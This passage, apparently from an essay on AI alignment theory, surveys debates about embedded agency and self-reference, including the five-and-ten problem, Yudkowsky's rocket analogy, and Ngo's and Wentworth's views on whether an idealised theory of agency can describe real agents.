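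An experiment could test whether an ordinary agent has this problem with its own forecasts. The agent would forecast its behaviour many times, and researchers would show it half of the forecasts before it acted and withhold the rest from the part that decides. If both halves were equally accurate, its errors would have to come from something other than its reaction to the forecasts. If the forecasts it saw were much less accurate, and training on ordinary tasks widened the gap, the diagonal limit would matter for an agent that nobody had designed to be contrary. A proof that joint AIXI learns to behave well in all reasonable environments would also help, by showing that joint AIXI's known failure requires an adversary.

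### Building an agent or understanding one

Demski and Garrabrant discuss puzzles like the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent is bad at imagining what would happen if it acted differently. They treat these puzzles as signs that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of agency, and they think developers would be in a bad position if they built powerful systems with those concepts. They concede in a footnote that evolution built human brains by brute-force search without any understanding of the puzzles, so they don't claim that one has to solve them to build an agent. They also don't expect an AI system to fail simply because it has the weakness shown in the five-and-ten problem. They compare their own work to science and most other research on AI alignment to engineering.

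Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this approach in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth wants to know how fast one would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will launch a rocket from a cannon, that real weather is too complicated for exact theories, and that the pilot can steer.

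Beth agrees about the cannon. She argues that anyone who knew how to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. A theorem about flight in a vacuum wouldn't guarantee a landing, but people who had one might get a rocket there with the help of some steering jets.

*An extended rocket alignment analogy* replies that Newton's mechanics would have been useful but not sufficient, because getting to the Moon involved many other problems. Another weakness of the analogy is that its readers already know that planets and cannonballs obey simple laws, whereas part of the dispute is whether agents do.

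Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, used to think that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum, since human minds and neural networks are both messy. Physicists can describe momentum with exact equations. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write down a simple formula for it because an organism's fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its environment. Ngo called the opposite view realism about rationality. If intelligence is like fitness, a proof about an idealised agent may tell us very little about any real one.

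Ngo has since adopted something close to the view he criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free" and therefore expects technical alignment work to benefit from findings in economics, sociology and politics. If the same principles apply to people and to whole societies, there is more hope for a general theory of agency. But that theory might come from studying markets and institutions rather than logic, so his change of mind gives only limited support to research on self-reference.

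Wentworth also wants a general theory, but he would leave self-reference until later. He argues that the physical world is one large network of causes and effects, which doesn't refer to itself. Self-reference arises when an agent compresses the world into a model small enough to hold, because the model has to include the agent and therefore the model itself. The model can include itself as a quine does, with only the parts needed for a given question worked out.

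Wentworth would therefore begin with maps that don't affect what they describe, and ask which questions a simplified map can answer reliably. He expects the answer to determine how we should judge maps that do. He also wants the theory to be computable, without "oracles or non-constructive existence theorems or other such magic". This rules out the reflective oracles that Wyeth and Hutter favour.

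One commenter under *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* suggested that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. An agent may give an event a probability of ½ because it doesn't know what will happen, or because giving any other probability would make that probability wrong, and these two kinds of belief may be fundamentally different. The commenter also doubted that a standard for judging ordinary maps would still work for maps that change the world.

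The results on scoring rules give some support to both the commenter and Wentworth. Ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts once forecasts affect events, as the commenter would expect. But training a forecaster to ignore its own influence can fix this, which is closer to what Wentworth hopes for.

A harder test for Wentworth is the newspaper whose report can save a bank or ruin it, and be accurate either way. He would have a good answer if a theory of ordinary maps could explain which report to print. But if the theory had to add a preference for the bank's survival, the commenter would be right that self-reference requires something new.

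Ngo's former doubts would carry less weight if an idealised theory correctly predicted something about a real agent before anyone had measured it, such as how much the agent's forecasts of its own behaviour change once it can read them. The doubts would carry more weight if every new kind of agent turned out to need its own theory. Demski and Garrabrant don't predict particular failures, so it is harder to say what would change their minds. The best evidence against them would probably be a record of developers correctly predicting, with today's concepts, how their systems would behave as they became more capable.
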